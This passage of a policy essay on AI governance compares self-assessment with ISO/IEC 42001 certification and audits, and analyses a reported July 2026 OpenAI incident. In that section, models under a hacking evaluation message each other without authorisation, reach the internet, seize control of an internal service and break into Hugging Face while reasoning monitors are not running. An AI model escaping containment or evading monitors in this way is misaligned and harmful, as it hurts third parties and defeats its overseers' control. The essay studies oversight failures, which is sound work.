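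These warnings do not measure how far companies' scores for themselves differ from an outsider's. Dotan and colleagues did not compare the two for the same companies, and neither the AIME draft nor the government's reply does so. The gap between the 76% of companies that disclosed commitments or similar activities and the 2% that disclosed an incident log is suggestive, but it does not show how companies scored themselves. Self-given scores seem likely to run high, especially where something depends on them, but how high is unknown.

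Defenders of self-assessment usually reply that it exists to find gaps, not to persuade outsiders. Dotan and colleagues write that their goal is "not to produce 'objective' scores". They see subjectivity as an advantage, because a score and the reasons for it can start a useful discussion about what to improve. They warn against using the model as a checklist or as false assurance of compliance. By this standard Larkfield's assessment succeeded. It took the operations manager perhaps a day or two and showed that nobody could stop Larkfield's agent, which matters far more than whether MAP 5.1 deserved a 4 or a 3.

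I think the reply is right about assessments that stay inside the company, but the makers of both tools also intended other uses.

 

Dotan and colleagues point out that investors and consumers struggle to evaluate companies with the AI RMF alone, and they scored OpenAI and Duolingo as outsiders. DSIT considered making AIME a condition of selling AI to the government. When a contract or an investment depends on the answers, the person filling in the form has a reason to choose the more flattering answer, so the respondents who wanted the answers audited were right to raise the issue.

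A company can keep the two uses separate. Larkfield could keep its scores internal, where a 1 does no damage and may lead to a fix, and show customers the underlying documents instead. A customer who asks whether Larkfield can stop its agent would learn much more from the record of a successful drill than from an average score of 3.5.

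## Certifying model developers: IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that wants to give outsiders more than its own scores to rely on can apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certification body, a firm that audits management systems. IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI all hold certificates from the same US firm, Schellman, for work on their AI models. The certificates differ mainly in how much of each company they cover.

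Two standards govern how certification bodies work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of all management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for audits of AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces requirements from both in a form it uses to check certification bodies, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

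### Preparing for the audit

In *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, Tamura (2025), a manager at Schellman, describes the steps. The company first sets the scope, meaning the AI systems, teams and sites that its management system will cover. It also identifies its role. A producer designs, builds, tests and deploys AI products, a provider supplies them to others, and a user only uses them. A company can have several roles. It then writes its policies, assesses risks and impacts, and chooses its controls.

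Many companies next carry out an optional gap assessment, which certifiers call a readiness assessment. The assessor compares current practice with the standard and lists what is missing, much as Larkfield's operations manager did for four NIST subcategories. A consultant can also recommend fixes, but a certification body may only establish the scope and whether the client is ready. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body may not give company-specific advice or use the assessment to justify a shorter audit later.

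The standard requires an internal audit and a management review. Internal auditors check the management system against the standard and the company's own rules, and top management then considers the results and decides what to change. In *ISO 42001*, also written for Schellman, Sigman (2025) considers a company ready for the outside audit once it has done its internal audits and dealt with the nonconformities they found. A well-prepared company has therefore fixed most of the obvious problems before the outside auditors arrive.

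### Stage 1 and stage 2

The outside audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors check whether the management system is properly designed. They read the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the Statement of Applicability, and they talk to the people in charge. According to Tamura, stage 1 usually takes one or two days.

The auditors then tell the company about any areas of concern. Suppose Larkfield requires staff to rate each risk as likely or unlikely, but its procedure doesn't define those terms. The auditors would point this out, and Larkfield would have time to fix it before it became a nonconformity. The gap between the stages is typically 4 to 12 weeks. If it exceeds six months, the auditors may have to repeat stage 1.

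In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents say. This stage takes three to nine days or more according to Tamura, and one to three weeks according to Sigman. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. At Larkfield, they might pick five updates to the customer-service agent and ask for the test report for each. An excellent testing policy would not make up for two missing reports.

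Initial audits cover every Annex A control in scope, according to Tamura. But the auditors look at only a sample of the records behind each control, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit report to include a disclaimer about this.

If audit evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, for example to safety, the audit team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body, which can change or end the audit. The rules reproduced by NABCB contain no general duty to warn the public. The certification body needs the client's written consent to share what it has learned, unless the law or the rules themselves require disclosure.

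### Nonconformities and the three-year cycle

The auditors record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. It would probably be major if Larkfield had never done an internal audit. A missing training record for one employee would be minor.

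The client must find the cause of a nonconformity and propose a correction. The auditors may not suggest either, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next visit. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. If it cannot do this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to accept the client's plan, so a newly certified company may still have minor problems to fix.

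Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a full recertification audit before it expires. Every surveillance audit must cover the internal audits, the management review, earlier nonconformities, complaints, changes and how the company advertises its certificate. Tamura says a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit and notes that auditors often check only a sample of the controls. The certification body can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the certification requirements.

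A year between visits is a long time for a company that releases several models in that period. The client must promptly report matters that may affect its conformity. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, a change of scope and major changes to processes, but not a much more capable model. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems, but the certification body decides how.

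### Who may issue a certificate

Anyone can issue a certificate, and Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first certified against ISO/IEC 42001 before the final draft had come out. Buyers can protect themselves by asking for an accredited certificate. Every year, an accreditation body reviews the certification body's procedures and its auditors' competence, and watches it carry out an audit. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States accredits Schellman. It also accredits BSI, a British certification body, for ISO/IEC 42001, as do its British and Dutch counterparts. Buyers can look up accredited certificates in CertSearch, a database that IAF (2025), an international association for accreditation, promotes for verifying suppliers.

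ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. Each must also have recently completed at least ten days of auditing or three management system audits. The team as a whole must understand the technologies in scope, such as machine learning, and be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

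These qualifications are reasonable for checking a management system, but an auditor with one year of AI experience would struggle to judge whether a developer's test for dangerous capabilities was any good. The certification body can bring in a technical expert to advise, although the expert may not act as an auditor. Team leaders may count three information security audits in place of three AI audits for up to two years after 2025.

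The impartiality rules are stricter. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, whatever they are called. It also may not outsource the certification audit. People who have advised a client normally wait two years before auditing it.

Before the audit, the certification body must ask the client whether any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, is off limits. If it concludes that it cannot audit the management system adequately without that information, the audit cannot take place until the client grants access. This is a good rule, although the certification body decides what counts as adequate.

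Anthropic announced its certificate six months before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, so the certificate is not evidence that Schellman, the certifier, met the published version of these AI-specific rules at the time. Schellman can apply them in later surveillance audits.

It is hard to say how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists totals for 16 standards, including 96,709 certificates for information security under ISO/IEC 27001, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The next edition, described in Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), counts certificates valid on 31 December 2025 and may include the survey's first worldwide total for ISO/IEC 42001.

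### How long the auditors spend

Audit time depends largely on how many people work on the AI systems in scope. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* lists audit times in auditor-days (one auditor working for one day) and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006.

A developer might have 120 employees who work full-time on its models, 40 contractors who work half-time, and 30 support staff who spend a third of their time on AI. That makes 120 + 20 + 10 = 150 full-time equivalents. For the 126–175 range, the table gives 13 auditor-days for an AI producer and 17.5 for a company with several roles.

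If this developer has several roles, its initial audit takes 17.5 auditor-days. Each of the two surveillance audits takes about a third of that, or nearly six days, so the auditors spend about 29 days on the company before recertification. The certification body would adjust these figures for factors such as complexity, risk and the number of sites.

At eight hours a day, the initial audit takes 140 hours. Even if the auditors spent all of that time on the 38 controls in Annex A, and none on clauses 4 to 10 or the report, they would have less than four hours per control. In that time they could interview the person responsible and read some records, but they could hardly repeat a serious safety test.

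Schellman says the initial audit typically costs from the $20,000s to the $40,000s, and each surveillance year costs $13,000 to $20,000 or more.

### Three certificates compared

IBM announced its certificate in Gauthier and Leist's post *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Anthropic (2025) announced its own on 13 January 2025. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked up the Anthropic and OpenAI certificates in CertSearch in July 2026 and give details of both in the references of *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

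| | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The AI management system of the Granite language models | Claude models, their deployments, and the research and development that supports them | The AI management system supporting the development and deployment of OpenAI's models and products |
| Roles | None named in the announcement | None named in the announcement | AI producer, AI developer and AI provider |
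| Certification body | Schellman | Schellman | Schellman |
| Statement of Applicability | No version named in the announcement | Version 1.4 of 31 July 2025, not public | Version 1.1 of 8 November 2025, not public |
| What outsiders can read | IBM's announcement | The announcement, the certificate and a database entry | A database entry |

According to Gauthier and Leist, IBM took under three months to complete certification for Granite, its family of language models that anyone may download and modify, and the audit found no nonconformities. That time is plausible if IBM was counting from stage 1, since the usual gap between the two audit stages can account for most of it. It would be very fast if it included building the management system, although IBM already had an AI governance programme.

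The absence of nonconformities could mean that IBM had prepared well or that the auditors did not look very hard, and readers would need the audit report to tell which. They can still believe that an accredited outside firm examined the management system for the Granite language models and found that it conformed to the standard. The certificate does not cover IBM's other AI work, or what a hospital does with Granite after downloading and modifying it.

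The announcement goes a little further than this in places, as when it quotes an IBM vice president calling Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar". The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 apply to management systems, so a family of models cannot meet them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certified companies not to imply that the certifier has certified a product, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. Gauthier and Leist are more careful about testing, and describe IBM's stress tests of Granite against real-world threats as going beyond what certification requires. The certificate is therefore not evidence about those tests.

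**Anthropic.** Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's scope as including "AI Research & Development activities supporting the above services". This is the most useful part of the scope, because developers use new models internally before selling them, and many safety problems arise at that stage. A scope that covered only the finished Claude products could have left out this research and development.

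Anthropic says in its announcement that the certificate validates its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements. Readers can believe that Schellman found testing and monitoring arrangements that conformed to the standard. But "rigorous" is Anthropic's own word, since ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how rigorous testing must be. Readers also cannot tell which risks the company accepted or which Annex A controls it left out.

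**OpenAI's** certification has the broadest scope of the three on paper, covering the development and deployment of its models and products in general. The scope also names OpenAI's roles, which makes it harder for the company to argue that, for instance, a developer's duty was outside the audit. Readers can believe that OpenAI has a management system for this work and that Schellman found it conformed to the standard. The scope doesn't tell them how the system applies to a particular experiment, which became a pressing question after OpenAI's security incident of July 2026.

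The certificate is also easy to overlook. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names several security and privacy certificates but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which shows the audit frameworks that cover each product, has no column for the standard.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that none of this addresses whether the staff understand what they are building. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code. If a company's procedure requires an engineer to approve each change, auditors can confirm the approval, but the engineer may have approved a thousand lines without understanding them.

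Bodkin and colleagues say that ISO/IEC 42001 audits check "whether management processes exist", which is slightly unfair. Stage 2 also tests whether people follow the processes, and clause 7.2 requires staff to be competent. But their criticism still holds, because a competent engineer can fail to understand a particular change. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and question the people responsible, who must answer without help from AI. If those people cannot explain a piece of work, its development stops until they can. A pilot of at least 22 such audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, roughly seven times the 140 hours calculated above for a full ISO/IEC 42001 audit of a 150-person developer.

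### Certificates for named products

Other companies have chosen much narrower scopes. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in November 2024 for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings.

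A buyer may find such a certificate more useful than a broad one. A law firm that wants to use Copilot can see at once that the certificate covers that product. It can also read the certificate and the audit report on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal. If the firm wants a certificate for its own use of Copilot, it can rely partly on Microsoft's, but it still has to hire an assessor to examine its own controls.

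However, the narrow scope is a weakness for anyone worried about the safety of frontier models. The Copilot certificate is not evidence about how Microsoft manages an unreleased experimental model. AWS likewise chose four services, and its clean surveillance result applies only to those four.

A scope statement can be both short and precise. In a footnote to its announcement, ServiceNow, a business software company, names the AI offering in scope, the company's roles as AI producer and AI provider, and the version and date of its Statement of Applicability. IBM's announcement names the models but omits the company's roles and the version of its Statement of Applicability.

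### What the certifiers can say for themselves

Certification is attractive mainly because someone outside the organization does the checking. An outside auditor might well have found the AI system that was missing from Larkfield's inventory, and would have had no reason to be embarrassed by the omission.

Certification also creates deadlines. A company is more likely to review its risk assessment every year if an auditor will ask for the review on a set date. The management system must assign responsibilities, so the auditor can ask a particular person why something was not done. If there is a nonconformity, the company must find its cause, and the certifier must check whether the correction worked. A self-assessment can list the same problem every year without anyone having to act.

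Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the certificate. Sigman notes that Microsoft requires one from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. Those suppliers cannot ignore a major nonconformity. Certification could plausibly improve a careless company in these ways, though none of this proves that certified developers have safer systems.

### Scope and payment

Critics point out that the client chooses what the auditors examine, so a developer could certify its customer-service chatbot and leave out the laboratory where it trains its most capable models. Certifiers can reply that ISO/IEC 42006 requires the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. They must also check that the client's risk assessment covers connections with anything outside the scope, such as shared computers or an outsourced function.

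The reply works for a system already in scope. If a company certifies its chatbot, it cannot simply exclude the team that handles the chatbot's failures. But these rules would not force the company to add its other models. Readers can best protect themselves by studying the scope statement and asking what the company has left out.

The client also pays the certification body and can hire a different one next time, so a certifier that finds many problems may worry about losing business. Certifiers can cite the ban on consulting, the separate decision-maker and the accreditation body's yearly checks as safeguards. They also need insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The initial fee is in the tens of thousands of dollars, so no single audit seems worth losing the accreditation that all their other audits depend on.

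A large client is worth more than that last argument implies. Gauthier and Leist describe IBM's relationship with Schellman as long-term and say it has helped IBM meet several compliance objectives, so the ISO/IEC 42001 fee is presumably only part of the business. Having a famous AI developer as a client is also good advertising. This does not show that Schellman was lenient with anyone, but it does have an incentive to be, and evidence on client-paid auditors in other industries gives good reason to take that incentive seriously.

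### Samples and private reports

Sampling is more likely to find frequent failures than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if one piece of work in ten would fail an audit, their auditors would need at least 22 audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure. If only one in a hundred would fail, 22 audits would have about a 20% chance of finding one (1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.2). The same arithmetic applies to an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who picks test reports at random.

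Certifiers can fairly answer that their job is to judge the management system, and that a system that fails once in a hundred cases may still be decent. They can also choose the riskiest records instead of picking at random, and return the following year. But if a developer's worst possible failure is a catastrophe, one lapse in a hundred could matter far more than the other 99 cases, and a certificate is weak evidence that no such lapse has occurred.

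Readers might be able to judge these matters from the audit report, but they usually cannot see it. Certifiers have a good argument for confidentiality, because a company that expected every finding to become public would have reason to hide problems from the auditors. A report might also describe security weaknesses that an attacker could use.

But this doesn't justify keeping everything private. The confidentiality rules allow disclosure with the client's consent, and Microsoft already offers customers the report for Copilot. A Statement of Applicability should be even easier to publish because it doesn't contain the auditors' findings. Anthropic and OpenAI could remove the sensitive details and release the rest. Outsiders could then at least check whether either company had excluded a control, such as the one on monitoring its systems in operation.

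## OpenAI's July 2026 security incident and what its certificate covered

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

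OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system behind its models, not the models themselves, so the break-in alone proves little about the certificate. But OpenAI had several warnings beforehand, and management system auditors examine how a company handles warnings.

### The warnings

Most of what outsiders know about the warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw unauthorised messages between models and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation where the models were again using their message channel. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

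The models' activity caused an outage in an internal software service, and on 5 July responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported a flaw to its developer. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The models regained internet access the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

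Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own models. On 20 July, it linked them to the break-in and told Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had by then gone about a week without knowing what its models had done.

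OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

### Who was responsible for responding

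OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company describes as informed by ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF, refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. Under the safety plan, staff assess whether an event counts as a safety incident, determine its severity and notify the appropriate teams.

A model that escapes from its test environment could fall under either plan. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security. On 5 July, however, the company handled it mainly as a security problem. Its responders closed the holes they had found, while the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message channel or its significance. Other people at OpenAI had seen the channel in late May, and responders had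 come across it again on 27 June.

OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual safety or security categories, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its account of 27 June does not explain why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Their reasons matter a lot to an auditor, because breaking a stopping rule and having no rule to follow are signs of different faults in the management system.

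### The August plan

In its plan of action, OpenAI promises to add a protocol for misbehaving models to its safety incident plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

OpenAI's most precise commitment is about response time. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The models should therefore run for no more than about an hour after detection, but they ran for a week after the alert of 27 June.

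An auditor could check this commitment from records of alerts and pauses. Much of the rest is harder to check because OpenAI describes it as under development. For example, the company has not published the severity levels and is still building tools that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers a page.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype, and a month later its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to require reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the incident, is trained by trial and error or uses tools in an evaluation.

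### What an auditor could have written

The table lists the requirement relevant to each failure. The AI RMF entries assume that OpenAI and an assessor had agreed to use the framework's subcategories as audit criteria.

| Requirement | Failure it touches | When could an auditor have written a nonconformity? |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 8.1: set criteria for processes and control them accordingly | Staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June | Beforehand, if OpenAI had no criteria for stopping a run |
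| Clause 9.1: decide what to monitor, then analyse and evaluate the results | The June alert did not lead to a wider review | Only afterwards |
| Clause 10.2: correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | Evaluations resumed on 7 July while the causes remained | Only afterwards |
| A.3.3: a process for reporting concerns | The late-May sighting did not reach the right leaders | Only afterwards, if staff departed from the process |
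| A.6.2.6: define how to operate and monitor an AI system | Reasoning monitors did not run on these evaluations | Beforehand, if "operation" includes internal tests; otherwise not at all |
| A.8.4: a plan for telling users about incidents | OpenAI had no standard for disclosing misbehaviour by its models | Not at all, if it had a plan for its users |
| MEASURE 2.4: monitor the system in production | Reasoning monitors did not run on these evaluations | Not at all |
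| MEASURE 2.7: evaluate and document security and resilience | Tests of the environment missed the flaws that the models exploited | Only afterwards |
| MANAGE 4.1: carry out plans for monitoring and incident response after deployment | Nobody had clear rules for stopping or restarting a run | Not at all |
| MANAGE 4.3: communicate incidents, and follow processes for tracking and responding to them | What staff learned in May and June did not reach the leaders who needed it in July | Only afterwards |

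Clause 8.1 gave an auditor the best chance of finding a problem early. Months before the incident, an auditor could have asked an on-call engineer what would oblige them to stop an evaluation. If the engineer had said they would use their judgement, the auditor would have had a case for a nonconformity, though OpenAI could have replied that the clause doesn't specify how detailed the criteria must be. The August plan suggests that OpenAI had no adequate criteria for such an event. But if it did have a written rule and the staff followed it, clause 8.1 would not support a nonconformity even now, however bad the decision looks.

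The strongest finding after the incident would come under clause 10.2, which requires an organisation to correct a nonconformity, look for its causes, check whether similar problems exist or could occur elsewhere, and review whether its action worked. An incident is a nonconformity only if it breaches a requirement. This one very probably did, because OpenAI's own framework describes models as running in isolated environments with restricted outside connections by default. In early July, responders dealt with the flaw they had found, but not with the reasons why models kept attacking the service or why the sighting in May had not led to effective action. Within three days of the alert, the models had found another way out.

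Clause 9.1 is a weak requirement because it lets the organisation choose what to monitor. If OpenAI had documented why it monitored coding work more closely than evaluations, an auditor visiting in spring would have had little to object to. After the June alert, OpenAI had a result to analyse, and an auditor could fairly ask to see the analysis.

Control A.3.3 may only partly fit the late-May sighting. The standard's guidance on it covers matters such as anonymity and protection from reprisals as well as timely escalation to management, so it seems to have been written at least as much for whistleblowers as for engineers who notice something odd in a log. OpenAI's framework lists employee escalation as one way of detecting incidents, so a process probably existed on paper. Nobody outside the company knows whether the internal team used it.

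For MEASURE 2.7, OpenAI could show that it had tested and validated the environment before the incident. An assessor might have asked whether anyone had tested it against an attacker as capable as the prototype. The subcategory does not require this, so OpenAI could have achieved the outcome with tests that were too easy.

### Models that nobody has deployed

Several of these requirements assume that a system has been released. MEASURE 2.4 applies to systems "in production", and MANAGE 4.1 begins with "post-deployment". OpenAI had not released the prototype and was running it on its own computers to measure what it could do, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. On a literal reading, a developer could achieve both outcomes for its released products while leaving its most capable model unmonitored.

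A.8.4 has a related problem because it concerns users, and Hugging Face was the victim of the prototype but had never used it. OpenAI communicated quickly once it understood what had happened, telling Hugging Face that day and the public the next. It was less prepared to decide when to disclose such incidents in general. After reports of another incident, in which its models had filled a German wiki, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks.

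EU and California laws have similar gaps. The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer has put a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. California's law on frontier AI expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED. OpenAI's framework, which it wrote partly to comply with these laws, covers internally used models only "in some cases".

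An assessor can avoid the problem by considering what a model can do and access, rather than its release date. OpenAI's new rule on reasoning monitors similarly depends on a model's capability and its use of tools. An auditor and client could agree on similar wording for A.6.2.6 before an audit. Otherwise, the client can argue that a test is not "operation", and the auditor would have trouble proving that it is.

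### What the private documents would settle

It is unclear whether OpenAI had its certificate when the warnings began. Its Statement of Applicability dates from November 2025, and Bodkin and colleagues found the certificate in a public database in July 2026. Of two websites that track vendors' certificates, EFROS listed no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for OpenAI as of May 2026, while StackPosture listed one as verified on 10 June. EFROS may have missed the certificate because it relied on OpenAI's Trust Portal, whose introduction omits it. The certificate was probably in force by the June alert, and may have been in force in May.

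The scope is also ambiguous. "Development" would normally include testing a new model, but OpenAI could argue that a prototype it never meant to sell belongs to research. Its information security certificate does little to resolve this. OpenAI describes that certificate as covering its API and two versions of ChatGPT, and does not list the research environment where the incident took place.

The Statement of Applicability would show outsiders whether OpenAI had left out A.3.3 or A.6.2.6, and why. The audit report would show whether Schellman's auditors had looked at evaluations of unreleased models and whether they had raised any nonconformities. To see what OpenAI did after 5 July, outsiders would also need its corrective action records, which clause 10.2 requires it to keep.

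Independent investigators have not filled these gaps. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini. The public account of the decisions made in May and June is therefore OpenAI's own. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

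### Did the certificate fail?

Critics would have good grounds to say that if a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate during failures like these, the standard misses what matters. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security expert Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's security team knew its models were exploiting the software service and still failed to add monitoring, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". California alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs and that its officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. If OpenAI logged those events before an audit, an auditor who read the incident log should have seen some of them.

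These were failures of escalation, monitoring and authority, which the standard covers, so certifiers cannot answer that it was never about the safety of models. A vague scope doesn't fully explain the failures either. Anthropic's certificate explicitly includes research and development, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its models during testing before release. That doesn't show that Anthropic mishandled any warnings, but it shows that having research in scope does not prevent such incidents.

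Critics who blame the standard go further than the evidence allows. Outsiders can't tell whether the standard was flawed, the audit was weak, or a good audit happened to sample other records. Clause 8.1 gave the auditors a reason to ask about stopping rules, but the public doesn't know whether they did.

Defenders reply that certification does not mean a company will have no incidents. CEPA, a policy research centre, says the certificate confirms that a company has a process to identify and manage AI risks, but does not guarantee how its products behave. On this view, a company should be judged on whether it corrects its failures, and OpenAI has stopped the model, published its findings and rewritten its procedures.

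This argument is right about what a certificate promises, but it is too generous to OpenAI if it only assesses the company's response from August onward. The duty to correct failures already applied on 5 July, when OpenAI had evidence of a serious compromise. Two days later, OpenAI restarted the evaluations. If a good plan written after the damage were enough to meet that duty, no incident could ever count against a certified company.

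The critics' best point is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide when a dangerous test must stop. OpenAI could therefore have met clause 8.1 with a rule too weak to stop the run on 27 June. This made the certificate poor evidence that OpenAI would stop a dangerous test in time, even if the audit was competent.

At its next surveillance audit, Schellman can check whether the new rule is any better. Its auditors could compare the time of the page with the time of the pause for every severe alert since August. They should look hardest at alerts that staff dismissed as false within the half hour, because dismissing an alert is the easiest way to keep an evaluation running under the new rule.

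## What certificates and paid audits achieved in other fields

To find out whether certified companies are safer than others, researchers have to compare many organisations on an outcome they can measure. OpenAI's incident is not enough, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without a certificate. Researchers have made such comparisons for certificates in environmental management, quality management and workplace safety. They have also run a large experiment on auditors who, like ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, are paid by their clients.

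### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system's rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified each team every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

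Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
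- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had not been told to expect this.

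These checks showed that many of the old system's reports were false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without being suspiciously low.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
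|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

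About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which seldom closed a plant that was slightly over a limit but often acted against the worst polluters.

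The experiment tested the four parts together, so it does not show that changing who pays would be enough. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised when it began. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if nobody re-measures the pollution, a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose.

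### Better companies or better results?

When certified companies have good results, the certificate may have improved them, or they may have been good already and found it easy to get. The second explanation is a selection effect. Selection can also work the other way, if companies with bad records seek certificates to repair their reputations. Random assignment removed the selection problem in Gujarat, but companies choose whether to get an ISO certificate.

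In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) tried to separate the two for ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires a management system without specifying the results a company must achieve. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air laws, of which 151 held a certificate by the end of 2001. They used government records to measure how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of the rules.

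Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Potoski and Prakash then used each facility's earlier record, inspections, emissions and size to model which facilities would seek a certificate, and adjusted the comparison for this. After the adjustment, certification reduced the time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

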